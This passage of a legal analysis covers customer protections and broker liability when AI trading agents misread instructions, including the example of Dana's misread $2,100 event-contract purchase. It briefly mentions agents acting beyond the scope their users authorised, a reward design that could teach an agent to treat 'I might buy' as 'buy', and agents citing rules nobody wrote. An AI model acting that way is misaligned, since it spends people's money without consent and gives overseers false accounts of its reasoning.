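New York law governs Public's agreement and limits both terms. New York courts don't apply such a promise to a lawsuit between the two parties unless the contract makes that unmistakably clear. They also don't let a firm use a liability cap to avoid liability for gross negligence.

### Waiving a duty, or agreeing that none arose

Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act, the SEC's rules under it, or the rules of a self-regulatory body such as FINRA. Section 215(a) of the Advisers Act does the same for the duties of investment advisers.

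Both sections stop a firm from escaping a duty it has, but a firm can still offer a service that never creates the duty. Compare two clauses:

- "If we recommend unsuitable shares, you will not hold us responsible."
- "We carry out your orders and do not recommend shares."

Section 29(a) voids the first clause because it is a waiver. The second is valid as long as the agent does not recommend shares. If it does, the clause no longer protects the broker. To narrow its duties, a firm has to change what its agent does, not just the contract.

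Courts have disagreed about no-reliance clauses, in which a party agrees that it did not rely on the other side's statements. In *Rogen v. Ilikon* (1966), a federal appeals court saw no fundamental difference between such a clause and a waiver of rights based on those statements. In *Harsco v. Segui* (1996), another appeals court enforced a no-reliance clause between sophisticated companies that had negotiated it in detail. *Harsco* supports a broker's case much less when the customer only tapped "accept" on a phone, because that customer negotiated nothing.

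Robinhood's employee agreement has clauses of both kinds. One describes the agent as carrying out strategies the user configures, which is accurate for some users. Another warns testers that if the agent trades unattended, they may not see quotes, disclosures or confirmations, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law", and that they will have no claim as a result. This second clause looks like a waiver where the Exchange Act requires the disclosures. Robinhood limits the clause to what the law permits, which may keep it from being void but leaves testers to work out which rights they still have.

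The SEC objects to similar wording in advisers' contracts. Under its 2019 interpretation, an adviser and client can agree on a narrow service, such as managing one account and ignoring the rest, but they can't agree that the adviser is not a fiduciary. The SEC also said that an adviser could hardly ever use a "hedge clause" with a retail client. Such a clause claims to remove the adviser's liability even where the client has legal rights that no contract can waive. Clients may believe it and never complain. In 2022 the SEC fined the adviser Comprehensive Capital Management $50,000 for using a hedge clause.

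LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reads Robinhood's "all risk" clause as making users responsible even for the AI's regulatory or criminal violations. But regulators are not parties to the contract, so the clause can't stop them from punishing the broker.

Customers who trade event contracts get less protection here too, because the Commodity Exchange Act has no general provision like Section 29(a). They have to rely on state contract law and specific CFTC rules.

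### Arbitration clauses

A broker can require customers to take disputes to private arbitration. In *Shearson/American Express v. McMahon* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that section 29(a) of the Exchange Act protects the duties the Act imposes but not the right to enforce them in court.

FINRA bars brokers from using these clauses to limit the claims a customer can file or the awards arbitrators can make, so a cap of 12 months' fees could be challenged. Public's cap covers both its broker and the parent company that supplies the agent, but FINRA's rule binds only the broker.

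SoFi's advisory business uses a clearer clause. Its *Insights Customer Agreement* sends disputes to arbitration but expressly preserves the client's rights under the Advisers Act and other securities laws.

The CFTC is stricter in one respect. A futures broker may not require retail customers to sign an arbitration agreement as a condition of service. The broker must also leave them free to use the CFTC's reparations programme, a cheap way to bring claims against registered firms. This probably explains why Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* lists a separate arbitration agreement for futures.

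### Unfair terms in Britain and the EU

Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties, contrary to good faith and to the consumer's detriment. A firm can't exclude its duty to provide a service with reasonable care and skill. FCA rules also prohibit regulated firms from excluding their regulatory duties. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms uses much the same test of imbalance and good faith.

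Both laws largely exempt terms that define the main service if they are clear, and British law also requires them to be prominent. A platform could therefore still offer only to carry out rules that the customer writes, but it could not hide that limit in small print while advertising an agent that looks for opportunities overnight.

British law automatically treats an arbitration clause as unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000. A customer of a regulated firm can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers as well as financial firms, but these do not give customers a right to compensation.

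### What a broker has to supervise

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, confirms that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Robinhood must still supervise its own business of accepting orders from outside agents, even if it is right that it does not supervise the agents themselves.

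A broker that hosts the agent has more to supervise. It needs to test the agent before launch, restrict what it can do and have people review what it did. FINRA holds brokers responsible for functions they outsource, so the broker can't pass this duty to the company that built the model.

An older FINRA rule, Rule 3260, fits these agents badly. It allows a broker to use discretion in a customer's account only after the customer has authorised a "stated individual" in writing and the broker has accepted the account as discretionary. Software is not an individual, so if a hosted agent chooses shares unattended, the broker has to argue that the discretion belongs to the customer or admit that it has not followed the rule.

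The SEC's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look erroneous in price or size. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes and later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. For many of Robinhood's share orders, the market maker is the firm with direct access. Futures exchanges and clearing brokers have comparable rules for event contracts.

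These controls mainly protect markets and brokers from very large errors. A $2,000 order at the current price would pass, even if it ruined the customer. A platform could add a check based on the customer's history, so that an agent that has never spent more than $50 at a time would need the customer's approval to spend $2,000.

FINRA warns that agents may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", and that reward functions, the scores that a model learns to raise during training, may be badly designed. If a vendor gives its agent a higher score whenever a conversation ends in a trade, the agent may learn, without being told to, to treat "I might buy" as "buy".

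FINRA suggests that firms consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and having people check the results. FINRA says its later article on agents creates no new requirements either. In its next annual report, FINRA asks brokers to tighten their controls on AI and lists event contracts as a compliance risk, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

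Securities brokers must record the terms of each order and whether they used discretion. Futures brokers must also keep written communications that lead to a trade. Neither rule clearly covers a model's reasoning. That reasoning would be weak evidence anyway, since DXRG's agents often cited rules that nobody had written. Investigators would learn more from the customer's exact words, the data the agent received, its tool calls, the approval setting and the model version, which would allow them to rerun the same situation.

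When a customer uses an outside agent, the original conversation is stored on the developer's systems. Robinhood warns that the AI provider's terms, not Robinhood's, govern any data the customer shares with that provider. A customer in a dispute should therefore save the conversation. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended transaction logs and a process for customer disputes.

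### One misread instruction

Suppose Dana types, "Watch the contract on a January rate cut. I might put $2,000 into it if it falls to 40 cents." She has switched off approvals. At 3 a.m. the price reaches 40 cents, and the agent buys 5,000 contracts for $2,000, plus $100 in fees at 2 cents per contract. The Federal Reserve leaves rates unchanged, the contracts expire worthless, and Dana loses $2,100.

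This mistake could already happen through the Webull software described on PyPI, and it could happen with Robinhood's hosted agents once they can trade event contracts.

Dana is unlikely to get the money back from whoever sold her the contracts. Exchanges cancel trades mainly when the price is obviously wrong, and 40 cents was the market price. A court may uphold a trade even at an obviously wrong price. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate, because the winning side's programmer had not known the other side would be making a mistake.

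#### The platform

If the platform hosts the agent, Dana's best claim is that the trade was unauthorised. A CFTC rule bars a futures broker from placing a trade unless the customer has specified the exact contract and amount or has given written authority to trade without such approval. Dana would have to produce her message and the order, and show that she objected promptly.

By switching approvals off, she permitted the platform to carry out her instructions without asking again. The platform would call this written authority, but it does not cover something she never instructed. If the platform claims broader authority to choose her trades, it is describing discretion, which strengthens the case that it was acting as an adviser.

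Blaming the model may not protect a platform from liability either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. The decision does not bind American courts, but its reasoning fits an agent that a platform puts in its own app.

Dana's claim is much weaker if she connected an outside agent. American law on electronic transactions generally attributes a program's acts to the person using it, so the platform could treat the order as hers. She would need to show that the platform itself failed, for example by ignoring a $100 spending limit she had set.

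#### The vendor

If a separate start-up sold Dana the agent, she could sue the start-up for breach of contract or misrepresentation. She would have to prove what the start-up promised about following instructions, that the agent did not perform as promised, and that this failure caused the purchase. A contract that supplies the agent "as is" promises very little. If she paid $20 a month and the contract has a cap like Public's, she could recover at most $240, about 11% of her loss.

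A negligence claim might avoid the contract's promises, but many states bar such claims when a defective product causes only financial loss. If the start-up was a commodity trading adviser, federal law lets customers who paid for its advice sue it for actual damages caused by its violations. But an honest misreading is not fraud, and Dana would struggle to show that a failure to register caused her loss.

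#### The model developer

The developer is the hardest of the three to sue. When a platform hosts the agent, Dana may have no contract with the developer. She would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the purchase, rather than her wording or the platform's instructions to the model.

An expert could run the same model on the same situation 100 times. If it buys in 60 of those runs, the problem is systematic, and the expert could then change the platform's instructions to test whether they are the cause. If it buys only once, Dana may have been unlucky, and a court would have to decide whether a 1% error rate is acceptable in software that spends people's money.

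Bad data is another possible cause. Miczulski describes a December 2025 study in which trading agents acted on fabricated news, and some treated positions they had sold as still held. Dana's expert would have to rule out both.

European law would not help her much. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not trading losses.

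### How much the customer could recover

Damages usually depend on what would have happened if the firm had done nothing wrong, so the same $2,100 loss can lead to different awards.

| Wrong | Comparison | Dana's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised trade | No trade | $2,100 |
| Unsuitable trade | A suitable trade | $1,995 |
| Excessive trading | A reasonable amount of trading | $1,800 |

The first row covers the misread message. Without the misreading, Dana would have had no contracts and paid no fees, so she claims the whole loss.

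For the second row, suppose the agent proposed the purchase and Dana approved it, but the money was for her rent. An arbitrator might decide that $100 of contracts would have suited her. She would have lost that $100 and $5 in fees anyway, which leaves $1,995. Her approval could reduce the award further.

For the third row, suppose the agent lost the $2,100 through hundreds of small trades, $700 in fees and $1,400 to other traders. If a reasonable amount of trading would have cost $100 in fees and lost $200, the excess is $600 in fees and $1,200 in losses. In *Miley v. Oppenheimer* (1981), a federal appeals court allowed a customer whose broker had churned the account to recover both. An award limited to excess fees would be $600.

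A customer's remedy also depends on the law she sues under. Regulation Best Interest gives customers no right to sue, even over shares, although arbitrators can treat a breach as evidence of negligence. Under *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), clients who sue under the Advisers Act can cancel an unlawful contract and recover their fees, but not their trading losses.

Dana also has to limit her losses. If she sees the trade at 9 a.m., when the contracts are selling for 30 cents, she could sell them and get back $1,400 after another $100 in fees. If she keeps them in the hope of a rate cut, an arbitrator may award her only the $700 she would have lost anyway, or decide that she accepted the trade.

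Platforms have good reason to require users to object promptly. If Dana could wait for the result, she would disown the trade only if it lost money. With a 40% chance of a $2,900 profit after fees, that option would be worth $1,160 to her, at the platform's expense.

But a deadline is fair only if customers know it has started running. Under Robinhood's employee agreement, a tester is considered to have received a notice as soon as Robinhood sends it, "whether or not you actually access it", so the deadline could start running while the tester is asleep. Telling the agent about its mistake also doesn't count as a formal complaint, because the agent doesn't log complaints or pass them on.
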